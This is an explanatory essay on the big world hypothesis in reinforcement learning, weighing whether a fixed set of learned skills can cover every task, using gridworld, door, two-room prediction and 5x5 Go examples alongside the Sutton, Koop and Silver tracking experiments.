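# The big world hypothesis and whether a fixed set of learned skills can cover every task

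## Agents, tasks and what it means for skills to cover them

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, holds that in many decision problems the world is far larger than the system acting in it, so the system can only approximate good behaviour and has to keep revising its approximations. If they are right, an artificial agent that learns a set of skills and then stops learning should sooner or later meet a task that those skills do not cover. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what "skill", "task" and "cover" mean. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from reward, has fairly exact definitions of "skill" and "task", but its researchers use "cover" in at least three ways.

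### A robot on a hundred cells

Suppose a robot moves around a bare, square room of 100 cells, ten by ten. The robot is the *agent*, a system that receives observations, takes actions and may learn from the results. Everything it interacts with is the *environment*, including the rules that determine what its actions do. At each step the robot tries to move one cell north, south, east or west, and it stays put if a wall is in the way. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this room the state is just the cell the robot is on, so there are 100 states.

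Now put a charger in the north-east corner. After each step the robot receives a number, the *reward*, which is 1 if the step ended on the charger and 0 otherwise. (Once there, it can go on collecting by pushing against the wall.) What the robot tries to make large is the *discounted return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Discounting keeps this endless sum finite and makes a reward worth more the sooner the robot gets it.

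A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. For this robot, a policy can be drawn as an arrow in each cell. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the arrows. The south-west corner is 18 steps from the charger, so arrows that trace a shortest path give that corner a value of 10 × 0.9¹⁷, or about 1.67. Arrows that add a ten-step detour give it a value of about 0.58, and arrows that send the robot back and forth between two cells give it a value of 0. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

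If the reward in a room moves to the south-west corner, or each step onto a wet patch subtracts 1, the agent's best actions change even though the room stays the same. Researchers therefore define a *task* as a reward function in a given environment. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) uses the word this way. It describes a *zero-shot* agent, which could be given any reward function and act well on it at once, without further learning or planning. Under this definition, changing the reward creates a new task but adding a wall creates a new environment, a distinction that ordinary speech doesn't make.

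A *skill* is a learned policy that the agent keeps for reuse. Skills often come with a rule for where they may start and a rule for when they stop, and are then usually called *options*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option by its policy and these two rules. "Go to the east wall" is an option for the robot: it can start anywhere, its policy always moves east, and it stops in the last column. Some writers use "skill" more narrowly. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reserves the word for options that describe local and reusable behaviour. The wider sense is safer for comparing different systems, since many store whole policies with no start or stop rule.

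### Three meanings of "cover"

The simplest way for a set of skills to cover a task is to contain an optimal policy for it, which we call containment. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this for problems with several objectives whose relative importance isn't known in advance. Its *coverage set* includes, for every possible weighting of the objectives, at least one policy that no other policy beats under that weighting. Once the weighting is known, the agent looks up the right policy and runs it. If the robot stored 100 policies, one leading to each cell, it would cover every task of the form "get to that cell" in this sense.

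A set may also lack the right policy but come with a rule that can build it from the policies it has. Suppose the robot has only "go to the north wall" and "go to the east wall". Running one after the other takes it to the charger from any cell by a shortest path. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) study a more sophisticated rule for combining stored policies and prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite set serves infinitely many tasks. They call such a set a *behaviour basis*.

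Coverage by combination is easy to overstate. If the robot has four skills, "always north", "always south", "always east" and "always west", and a selector chooses among them afresh in every cell, those skills can express every policy of one arrow per cell. The robot has gained nothing, because finding the right selector is the original problem. A claim that skills cover tasks by combination should therefore include how hard it is to find the combination when a new task arrives. A selector can also have too little freedom. Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions can always express an optimal policy, while a predefined set of options may exclude it. A robot that has only the four wall runs, and must finish each run it starts, can never stop in the middle of the room, so if the charger is there, the best it can do is run across it.

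In the least demanding sense, a set of skills covers a new task if it helps the agent learn that task faster than it would from scratch. Exploration theory has its own version of this, the *policy cover*, which *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) defines as a set of policies in which, for every state, at least one policy reaches that state with close to the highest possible probability. The set typically needs about as many policies as there are states. The agent runs each policy in turn, records the rewards it finds in all the states it can reach, and uses that record to work out a good policy for whatever the reward turns out to be. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) likewise feeds the data from policy covers to standard methods that learn from stored experience, which can then optimise any reward.

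A policy cover is complete in one sense, but the agent still does the decisive part of its learning after the task arrives. The same is true of many skills that agents learn without reward. According to Touati and colleagues, such skills perform poorly on a new task without heavy further training, though they can speed that training up. Alver and Precup also report a head start on tasks that fall outside the assumptions of their proof. These results show promise for agents that keep learning, but they are weak evidence that a frozen set of skills is enough, since a frozen agent has no further learning to speed up.

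A set of skills can easily cover a task in one of the three senses but not in another, so each claim of coverage in the cases that follow needs checking against all three. For example, the 100 go-to-a-cell policies may well include none that is best for "reach the charger but keep off the wet patch", but a robot that had them would still learn that task quickly.

### Listing every policy

Under containment, the strictest meaning, there is a simple argument that a complete fixed set exists, provided the environment is small, finite and fully known. It rests on a classic theorem, which Roijers and colleagues restate. For any reward function, if the agent maximises a sum of rewards like the one above, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The robot can therefore act optimally by following one arrow per cell, without tossing a coin or remembering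 how it got there.

There are infinitely many reward functions, since a reward can be any number, but only finitely many policies, since each policy puts one of four arrows on each of 100 cells. In principle, somebody could list every policy, and the list would include a best one for any reward function. Because the robot knows the rules of the room, it can compute what each listed policy would earn under a new reward function and pick the best without learning anything more.

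Touati and colleagues make a similar argument that starts from rewards, in which one lists every reward function up to some chosen precision and learns the best policy for each in advance. They raise it only as what one could do by ignoring practicality. In the robot's room, it is the worse of the two options. If each cell carries a reward between 0 and 1, rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 11¹⁰⁰ reward functions, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴, and the answers are no longer exact. A rounding error of up to 0.05 per step can shift the value of any policy by up to 0.5, so the policy the robot picks may fall short of the best by as much as 1, where the maximum possible value is 10.

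The list of policies is shorter and involves no rounding, but it is still very long. Four choices in each of 100 cells give 4¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years to check them all. A single policy, though, fits in 25 bytes, because the arrow in each cell takes two bits.

Adding a few items to the room makes even one policy too large to write down in full. Alver and Precup ran their experiments on a grid of the same size, in which the agent has to pick up or avoid five items of two types, placed at random. The state now has to include the positions of the items as well as the agent's, which raises the number of states from 100 to something on the order of 10¹⁵. A table with one arrow per state would fill about 250 terabytes, and the number of such tables, 4 to the power 10¹⁵, has some 600 trillion digits.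 One such table exceeds the agent's *capacity*, the limit on what it can store and compute, so Alver and Precup used neural networks to approximate what they could not tabulate.

### What the count leaves open

The existence of 4¹⁰⁰ policies does not rule out a fixed set of skills, because the robot may need very few of them and may be able to combine a few into many. A robot that knows its room also does not need to list every policy. Standard planning methods can find an optimal policy without checking each one, in time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. But they solve each task afresh when it arrives, so they do not show that a stored set would be enough. The listing argument leaves open how large the set must be, whether the environment stays the same, and whether anyone can describe the tasks in terms fixed beforehand.

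The size of the set needed depends on which tasks count. If "every task" means every reward function, including those that reward particular moves, containment requires all 4¹⁰⁰ policies. This is because, for any policy, a reward function can give the robot 1 each time it follows that policy's arrow and 0 otherwise, which makes that policy the only optimal one. If each task is only to reach a single cell, 100 policies are enough.

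Two policies can sometimes cover an infinite family of tasks. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less of each. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two sites each yield 10 kilos of their mineral and the mixed site yields 4 kilos of each. Prices change daily, and each pair of prices is a different task. At prices *p* and *q* per kilo, the mixed site earns 4*p* + 4*q*. The better of the other two earns at least 5*p* + 5*q*, because the larger of 10*p* and 10*q* is at least their average. The company therefore never needs the mixed site, and two stored policies cover every pair of prices.

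All this assumes that the environment doesn't change. Suppose someone builds a partition across the robot's room with a gap at one end. In some cells, the stored arrows to the charger now point into the partition, so the robot stays there forever and earns nothing. The full list of 4¹⁰⁰ policies would still contain a best one for the altered room, because the list depends only on the cells and the actions. But to pick out that policy, the robot has to learn that the partition is there. Klissarov and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a ready-made skill for opening doors is applied to a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

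Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research tests a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in. This practice has produced policies that do badly when the environment changes even slightly, and that often fail when only the random numbers used to set the starting position change. A high score on new rewards in an unchanged room is therefore not evidence that a policy would do well if the room changed.

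The mining example also depends on how the owner can state a task. Two policies are enough because every task is a pair of prices. An owner with two sorts of client to keep happy may prefer the mixed site, but no pair of prices expresses that preference, so the two policies no longer cover every task, even though the mines haven't changed. Methods meant to handle any reward have a similar limit. Touati and colleagues show that the two leading families of such methods are guaranteed to produce exactly optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of measurable quantities. In the robot's room, a list of 100 quantities, one per cell, is enough for any reward that depends only on where the robot ends up. If the list has only "on the charger" and "on the wet patch", it can't express the task of keeping away from the window.

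## The argument of Javed and Sutton

A complete list of quantities works for the robot's room, but nobody could write one for a city. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reproduces Javed and Sutton's definition of the problems they have in mind. In these problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment. It can't perceive the whole state of the world or represent the value of every state or the best action in it, so it has to make sound decisions with a limited understanding.

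The hypothesis is about many problems, not all of them, and about the size of the world relative to the machine. The grid with five items is a big world for a machine that stores one arrow per state, but it may be a small one for a machine that finds a good rule.

Javed and Sutton presented their paper, "The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence", at Finding the Frame (2024), a workshop on the concepts and assumptions behind reinforcement learning. The workshop asked for papers of up to six pages, and theirs is an argument about how to frame the problem. Javed had given a talk on the idea in March 2023 in Amii's *AI Seminar* (2023), a weekly series at the University of Alberta. The abstract that Amii published makes a stronger version of the claim, that the agent can't represent the optimal policy "even in the limit of infinite data". An agent that is too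 small will therefore still be wrong however much experience it gets.

### Simon, Savage and Leung

The observation is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that the human mind's capacity for solving problems is very small compared with the problems it would have to solve to behave fully rationally. People therefore stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Simon called this condition *bounded rationality*, and his observation is close to Javed and Sutton's definition if the mind is replaced with an artificial agent. But bounded rationality alone gives no reason to keep learning, since someone who has found a good enough option might keep it for life.

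Leonard Savage, a statistician, built his theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) on a complete list of the possible states of the world and the consequences of each act in each state. He knew that nobody could plan even a picnic this way, and he meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified situations that leave out most distinctions. Someone has to choose what to leave out. A picnic planner might consider the weather and ignore the price of copper, but can't tell from within the small world whether that choice was a mistake.

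Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, called a learning problem a small world if the number of possible states is much smaller than the learner's memory, and a big world otherwise. Leung then worked out the best use of a bounded memory in each. In a small world the best learner is almost Bayesian, meaning it behaves nearly as if it kept a probability for every possibility and adjusted each one correctly as evidence arrived. In a big world the best learner behaves quite differently. It may, for example, treat related pieces of evidence as if they were independent, a habit called correlation neglect that is never optimal in a small world. Learners may also disagree in a big world when they would be bound to agree in a small one.

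Leung writes about human judgement, but the result also poses a problem for anyone who tests artificial agents in small environments. If the best way to learn depends on how large the world is relative to the agent, a method that works best on a ten-by-ten grid may be the wrong one for a city.

### Will bigger computers close the gap?

Javed and Sutton argue that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. This is their reply to the objection that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so an agent that is too small today might be large enough in twenty years. One of the two reasons given in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* is that more computing power lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, and finer data are harder to simulate. The thesis adds that a present-day smartphone camera can generate more data in a week than was used to train GPT-3,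 OpenAI's 2020 language model.

The other reason is that the environment includes other agents, which grow more complex as well. A simulation of a Go game against a beginner can treat the opponent's moves as more or less random, but simulating a game against AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level, requires reproducing its whole policy.

The point about sensors seems weak, because an agent can discard most of what a better camera records. For example, a more precise thermometer doesn't make a thermostat work worse.

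The Go example is better, but it supports a claim about simulating an opponent, and an agent may not need to simulate its opponent to beat it. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and did not need a separate model of each later opponent. There is no such guarantee in traffic, trade or conversation, because the best action often depends on what particular people are about to do. Javed and Sutton's reply is more convincing for those cases than for Go.

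The effect of limited memory depends on whether memory or complexity grows faster. *Learning in a Small/Big World* has a theorem about a sequence of learning problems in which both the number of states and the learner's memory increase. The loss due to limited memory shrinks to zero if memory grows faster than complexity, but not if memory grows at the same rate or more slowly. In the latter case, under a further assumption that keeps the probability from concentrating on a vanishing share of the states, performance eventually falls below any level it had reached before, even though the learner has more memory than ever.

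Javed and Sutton's argument therefore holds only if the complexity that matters to an agent grows at least as fast as the agent's resources. Their two reasons make growth plausible but give little indication of how fast it would be. An agent can never catch up with the whole world, because it is part of that world, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal model on that fact. But an agent smaller than the world can still be large enough for every task it is given.

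### From a big world to an insufficient set of skills

Even if the gap exists and will last, it doesn't follow that a fixed set of skills falls short. The argument needs roughly the following premises.

1. The world exceeds the agent: it has far more states than the agent could store answers for. (Empirical, and true of some problems and not others.)
2. Growth in computing power will not remove the difference. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
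3. So when the agent fixes its skills, it has to rely on a selective and approximate picture of the world. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Some future tasks will depend on details that the agent could neither keep nor compress into a rule. (Empirical. This is the extra premise.)
5. On those tasks, nothing the agent can select or build from its fixed skills will come close to the best policy. (Follows from 3 and 4.)
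6. So no set of skills fixed in advance suffices for every task. (Follows from 5.)

In premise 4, "compress" must also cover rules for working out the answer from whatever the agent can see at the time. For example, suppose the robot leaves its room and delivers parcels in a city with a million doors. Half of them open with a push and half with a pull. The robot gets one try at each delivery and has 10,000 bits of memory for doors.

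Suppose the doors look alike and a coin toss decided whether each one opens by pushing or pulling. The robot can store the answers for 10,000 doors and guess the rest, which gives a success rate of 50.5%. The best possible compression, which stores an inexact description of all the doors instead of an exact description of a few, would raise that to about 56%. If instead push doors have a flat plate and pull doors have a handle, a rule that takes up a few bits covers the whole city, including doors installed after the robot stopped learning.

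Both cities have a million doors, and the robot has the same memory in each. Premise 1 is true of both, but the conclusion holds only for the coin-toss city. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, and evidence that the world is large is not by itself evidence for that premise.

Javed gives a relevant example in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the parts of the body are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking relied on that sense, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They could have practised walking by sight beforehand, and the skill would surely have fitted in the brain. But there are countless other losses and injuries to prepare for, and nobody has the room or time to learn a backup skill for each. The example shows how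 premise 4 can be true even when every skill is small.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. One exception is enough to show that a fixed set of skills can't cover every task, so a critic could concede that the set will miss a few odd tasks and still doubt that they matter. It would be more useful to know how many tasks a fixed set misses and by how much, but the premises don't establish either.

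They also do not show that an agent which keeps learning would do better. It would do better only if the details it needs stay relevant long enough to be worth learning. If the robot spends a month delivering to the same 1,000 coin-toss doors, it can learn them all in one round and make no mistakes afterwards. It can then reuse the same memory for the next district's doors. Researchers call this kind of continual adjustment *tracking*. But if the robot visits each door only once, it will do no better than a robot that never learns. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton describes an approximation tuned to the agent's part of the world, which assumes that the agent stays there for a while.

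### The case for simple solutions

Javed and Sutton describe the opposing view that real problems have simple solutions, however large their settings. On this view, an *over-parameterised* agent, which has more adjustable numbers than the solution needs, can represent them. The plate-and-handle rule is an example of a simple solution.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives a more realistic example, comparing controllers for heating and cooling in three simulated buildings. One is a rule-based controller, like those in most heating equipment, which follows a few fixed rules and never learns. Four others start with no experience of the building and learn as they control it. In an office block, the rule-based controller led to emissions of 9.61 tonnes of CO₂, compared with 10.45 for the best of the four learners, and kept the temperature in the target range on more than 98% of days.

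In a mixed-use building the result was the reverse, with 68.09 tonnes for the fixed rules and 46.67 for the best learner. The thesis attributes this to the controllers there being able to adjust airflow as well as temperature settings, which took the problem beyond what simple heuristics handle well. The fixed rules did better in the office even though it was the larger world by number of measurements, with 56 state variables against 37, so the size of the world was a poor guide to whether a simple fixed solution would work.

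The thesis also tested an agent that had practised for ten simulated years in each building and fixed its policy before the test began. It caused lower emissions than all four learners in all three buildings. That is impressive for a fixed policy, but the agent had practised in the same simulator that the test used, so it faced no unfamiliar details.

The view can be applied to much more than heating. Perhaps the world is vast only because a few short rules have been running for a long time, and a large enough model could learn them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.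 They offered three explanations: fewer functions can solve all of a model's tasks as the number of tasks grows, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation if one exists, and deep networks tend towards simple functions that fit the data. The thesis argues that, if this is right, agents trained in increasingly rich simulated worlds should eventually transfer to the real one without further learning.

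*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect simplicity. It begins with a *No Free Lunch* result, proved by counting. Suppose a learner is trying to identify a function that assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at input 0. Nothing in the data therefore favours the guess most people would make, that 0 goes to 0. A learner that does better than chance must have started with a bias towards some functions.

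This is also a problem for Javed and Sutton. If the world's details are arbitrary, continual learning helps only with the exact cases the agent meets again. To recommend learning as a way to handle new situations, they have to assume that the world has regularities. But if it does, it's fair to ask why a large enough model couldn't learn them once and for all.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a bias towards short programs. In its ideal form, *Solomonoff induction*, the learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its predictions are competitive with those of any computable learner, up to constants that can be large. They also argue that there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

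The strongest case for simple solutions is roughly that learning works, so the world must be compressible, and that models seem to find the same compressed description as they grow. A model that had this description would need only to observe its surroundings and apply the description to each new task, so its weights could stay fixed.

This argument is serious, but it has gaps. A problem with a short description can still be hard to solve. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet nobody can compute perfect play on a full-sized board, and Solomonoff induction is not computable at all. A world with simple rules may therefore still exceed an agent's capacity.

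General rules also leave out particulars. An agent can't work out from physics alone which way an unmarked door opens or what a given customer wants this morning. A fixed rule may be enough if the agent can observe such facts when it needs them. But if it has to learn them over many encounters, it must store new information, in its weights or in some other memory.

Solomonoff induction revises its predictions after every observation. It is a fixed method of learning, not a fixed set of skills, so its success would be an argument for learning throughout life. Two models can converge and still have the same gaps, so the platonic representation hypothesis and the big world hypothesis could both be true.

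### Synthetic data and self-driving cars

By 2026 Javed and Sutton had founded Oak Lab, a Toronto company. Both had previously worked at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Oak Lab aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, so its founders now also have a commercial stake in the hypothesis.

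In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton restated the hypothesis as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent. He thinks this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. He cared what the investors he was talking to were thinking, for example, and he said that no *synthetic data* (training examples generated by a program rather than recorded from real events) could supply that. He called relying on such data "a big mistake". A little program generates a little world, which leaves out details such as the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors.

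Javed instead objects that synthetic data depend on human experts to decide which data are worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for instance, someone first has to understand the problem well enough to produce the right examples. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, suggested that the training results themselves would show which data helped. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday.

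That argument is about a bottleneck in human labour, and it could be right even in a small world. It would be much weaker if AI systems could design the data themselves. Sutton's argument would still hold, since a simulator that an AI system wrote would also be far smaller than the world. Huang pointed out that there can be infinitely many synthetic worlds, but an agent may need particular facts about this one. Fifty simulated universes, to use Javed's number, might all lack the facts that the drone needs.

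Huang's best objection was that, as she understood it, many of the newest self-driving car companies train their cars mainly in simulation, do some further training for real roads, and get good results. Javed didn't deny this, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. He supposed that they had several times trained a car, found an unacceptable gap between simulation and road, and fixed the simulator. Humans were getting feedback from the real world and passing it on to the car through the simulator, and he asked why the agent couldn't get that feedback itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will happen when the car actually drives.

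Javed's reply is only a partial answer. If his account of the engineering is right, the car learned its skills in a simulator that people kept correcting. But a company could reply that after enough rounds of correction, the changes become rare and small, and the frozen policy then covers nearly everything the car meets. Sutton's point doesn't rule this out, because an unexpected event doesn't always require a new skill. Braking, for example, is the right response to many things that no simulator contains. It would help to know how often a deployed car fails in ways that only new learning could fix, and whether that number keeps falling, but neither side offered such a record.

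Javed and Sutton are less opposed to simulators and ready-made skills than the phrase "a big mistake" suggests. They object to relying on these without further learning. Javed said that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", which the agents can correct from experience. Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of robots that have learned a great deal.

### What to build and how to test it

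In his 2023 talk, Javed argued that algorithms that work well for over-parameterised agents can fail when the big world hypothesis holds. His main conclusion, according to Amii's summary, was that the promising methods are algorithms that learn continually and need little computation.

An agent with limited computing power can run a larger network if its learning method needs fewer operations for each adjustable number, or weight. Suppose the agent can perform a million operations per step. With a method that needs 100 operations per weight, it can run a network of 10,000 weights. With one that needs five, it can run a network of 200,000. If 5,000 weights are enough to solve the problem, the extra ones are wasted, and the method that needs 100 operations may well learn faster. In a big world the agent can use all the weights it can get, so the method that needs five may do better even if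 it makes poorer use of each weight.

The ranking of two algorithms can therefore reverse between a small world and a big one, and tests should be able to reveal this. Javed's talk included an experimental protocol for comparing algorithms under big world conditions. One way to create such conditions is to limit the agent's memory, computation or, as in the 2024 paper, energy, rather than enlarge the environment. If two methods have the same resource limit, the less efficient one has to use a smaller network, as it would in practice. A test that gives both the same network and ignores the resources each uses would hide the main advantage of the more efficient one.

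Other researchers have taken up the idea. The Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montreal hosted a workshop called "RL in Big Worlds" on 15 August 2026. Vincent's call for papers, *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026* (2026), defined a big world as an environment more complex than the learning agent, which sees only a small part of the full state. Javed and Sutton were two of the eight organisers, so the workshop is not wholly independent evidence of interest. The papers there included "Imperfect World Models are Exploitable" (Assistive Autonomy, *Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026*, 2026).

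## A predictor too small for its world

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives two small problems on which an agent that *tracks* does better than one that *converges*. An agent that tracks keeps adjusting its solution, while the adjustments of one that converges shrink until it settles on the best solution it can represent. Both problems are *stationary*, meaning that the rules of the world stay the same. It was common at the time to think that an agent needs to track only if its world changes, and that a good learning algorithm should converge in a stationary one. The paper tested one of the main implications of the big world hypothesis, which Sutton and Javed published seventeen years later.

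### Two rooms and one number

A simpler example than either of theirs shows how this can happen. An agent alternates forever between two rooms, spending 100 steps in A, then 100 in B. A signal is always 1 in A and always 0 in B. Before each step the agent predicts the signal, and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the signal. Its whole memory is one adjustable number, *p*, which is also its prediction.

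If *p* never changes, the agent is off by 1 − *p* in A and by *p* in B. Its mean squared error is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which has a minimum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. An algorithm that converges, such as one that sets *p* to the average of all the signals so far, ends up at this minimum, and more data won't reduce the error.

A tracker instead moves *p* a tenth of the way towards each new signal:

*p* ← *p* + 0.1 × (signal − *p*)

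By the end of a stay in B, *p* is almost 0, so the first prediction in A is off by almost 1. Each further step in A shrinks the error to nine-tenths of what it was, and the squared error to 0.81 of what it was. Over the whole stay the squared errors add up to about

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

That averages about 0.053 per step over 100 steps, and the figure is the same in room B. In each room, the tracker's first seven predictions are worse than a constant 0.5, but the other 93 are better. Overall, its error is about a fifth of the best fixed prediction's.

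The rooms never change, but the best value of *p* jumps between 1 and 0 every 100 steps because the agent has to use the same number for both rooms. Klissarov and colleagues describe the general case, in which a process can be stationary given its complete history and still look non-stationary to an agent that keeps only a compressed summary of that history. According to lecture slides from McGill University's *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that sees both the current state and which environment it is in has an ordinary learning problem, while one that sees only the state has to keep adapting.

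### The Black and White problem

Sutton, Koop and Silver called their first counterexample the Black and White problem. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a master's thesis that Sutton supervised, describes it in more detail under the name Half-Moon World. An agent wanders at random around a ring of 20 squares, with ten black squares in a row followed by ten white. At each step it either moves to a neighbouring square or looks at the colour of its current square. It must predict the probability that it will see black if it looks.

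The agent again has one adjustable number, *w*, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−w) turns into a predicted probability of black. After each look, *w* changes by a *step size* times the difference between what the agent saw (1 for black, 0 for white) and what it predicted. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour it then saw. Since half the squares are black, the best fixed prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.69.

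Koop varied how often the agent looks. A visit to one colour lasts ten moves on average, so an agent that rarely looks gets little use out of what it learns there.

| Share of steps spent looking | Average looks per visit | Best step size tried | Loss when tracking | Loss of best fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

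A loss of 0.10 means that the agent typically gave the right colour a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.45 means about 64%. The loss depended heavily on the step size. With very small steps it approached 0.69, which is the loss from always predicting 50%. With very large steps it was worse than 0.69, because the prediction went so close to 0 or 1 that the agent had to see the other colour many times before the prediction recovered.

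Koop also tried a rule that makes *w* decay towards zero, so that the prediction drifts back to 50% between looks. This gave no improvement when the agent looked on 80% of steps, but it helped when the agent looked on 20%. When looks are rare, the last one is often old and gives little information about where the agent is now, so it helps to forget it.

### Practising from the current position

The second counterexample was the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. On the 5×5 board used in the experiment, Black, who moves first, can always win with perfect play. A perfect fixed policy therefore exists, but the two programs tested were too simple to be guaranteed to find it. Both added up weights for the small patterns of stones in a position and converted the total into a probability of winning.

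The converging program played 250,000 games against itself before each match game and then stopped learning. The tracking program started each match game untrained and played 10,000 games against itself before each of its moves, starting from the current position. Games on this board are usually decided within 25 moves, so the tracking program never played more self-play games in total than the converging program, and usually played fewer.

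Koop gives an example of the difference this made. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging program gives it a high weight. But in one position, Black needs to play near the corner to form two "eyes", enclosed empty points that make a group of stones impossible to capture. The converging program plays in the centre and loses the group. The tracker, which has just practised from that position, plays near the corner.

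Each match consisted of 200 games, half with each colour.

| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Tracker's wins as Black | Tracker's wins as White | Tracker's wins overall | Computing time per game, tracker / converging (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% | 3.5 / 10.1 |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% | 5.7 / 13.8 |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% | 9.1 / 22.2 |

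Limited capacity doesn't easily explain why the tracker's lead grew with the number of patterns. If the tracker wins because the programs can't represent enough, its lead should have shrunk. Koop suggests that richer patterns brought both programs closer to perfect play, where a slight edge is enough to win. It is also possible that the converging program hadn't converged, because 250,000 games were too few to settle 178,518 weights.

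The Go result also depends on the tracker knowing the rules exactly, which let it practise from the current position by simulating the rest of the game. Most agents can't do this. The approach is close to planning, and *Temporal difference search* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) later developed it into a search method. On 9×9 Go, with a million patterns, the method outperformed a basic version of Monte-Carlo tree search, a standard way of choosing moves by simulating games, when both ran the same number of simulations.

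The fixed knowledge still helped. Koop reports that Silver tested three versions of the program against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, at its weakest level. With only long-term weights, learned beforehand and then fixed, the program won 5% of games. With only short-term weights, learned during the game, it won 18%, and with both it won 32%. This result supports keeping an agent's stored skills and continuing to learn on top of them.

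### Where the advantage ends

If the agent in the two-room example changes rooms at every step, the tracker's *p* swings between about 0.474 and 0.526. It is always on the wrong side, because it has just risen when the next signal is 0 and just fallen when the next signal is 1. Its mean squared error is 0.526², or about 0.277, which is worse than the fixed prediction's 0.25.

For stays of *L* steps, the tracker's error works out as

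(1 − *q*) / (0.19 *L* (1 + *q*)), where *q* = 0.9^L

This gives an error of 0.254 for stays of ten steps and just under 0.25 for stays of 11, so tracking starts to beat the fixed prediction at 11 steps. The error falls to about 0.21 at 20 steps and about 0.10 at 50. A different step size would change the 11-step threshold. If *p* copies the last signal, the agent makes one mistake per stay and beats the fixed prediction once stays last more than four steps.

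Copying works well only because the signal has no noise. If the signal were a fair coin toss at every step, copying would have an error of 0.5, the tracker with a step size of 0.1 about 0.263, and the fixed prediction 0.25. Koop tested a world like this, where the best prediction is always 0.5. So the right step size depends on how noisy the signal is and how long the agent stays in one place, and some algorithms learn it from experience.

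The advantage also disappears if the agent has slightly more memory. An agent that can store which room it is in needs only the rule "predict 1 in A and 0 in B", which is never wrong and never needs updating. Storing the room takes one bit, provided the agent can detect when it has changed rooms, for example from a sign on the door. Without a sign, the agent can keep track of the room with a counter that runs to 100, once it has seen one change.

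This makes learning hard to distinguish from remembering. The rule "predict whatever you saw last" is a tracker with a step size of 1, but it is also a fixed rule with one bit of memory. No fixed prediction works in both rooms, but a frozen skill could cope with them if it had enough memory to record where it was. Such a skill fails only if the world contains more that matters than its memory can hold, and Lewandowski and colleagues try to prove when this happens.

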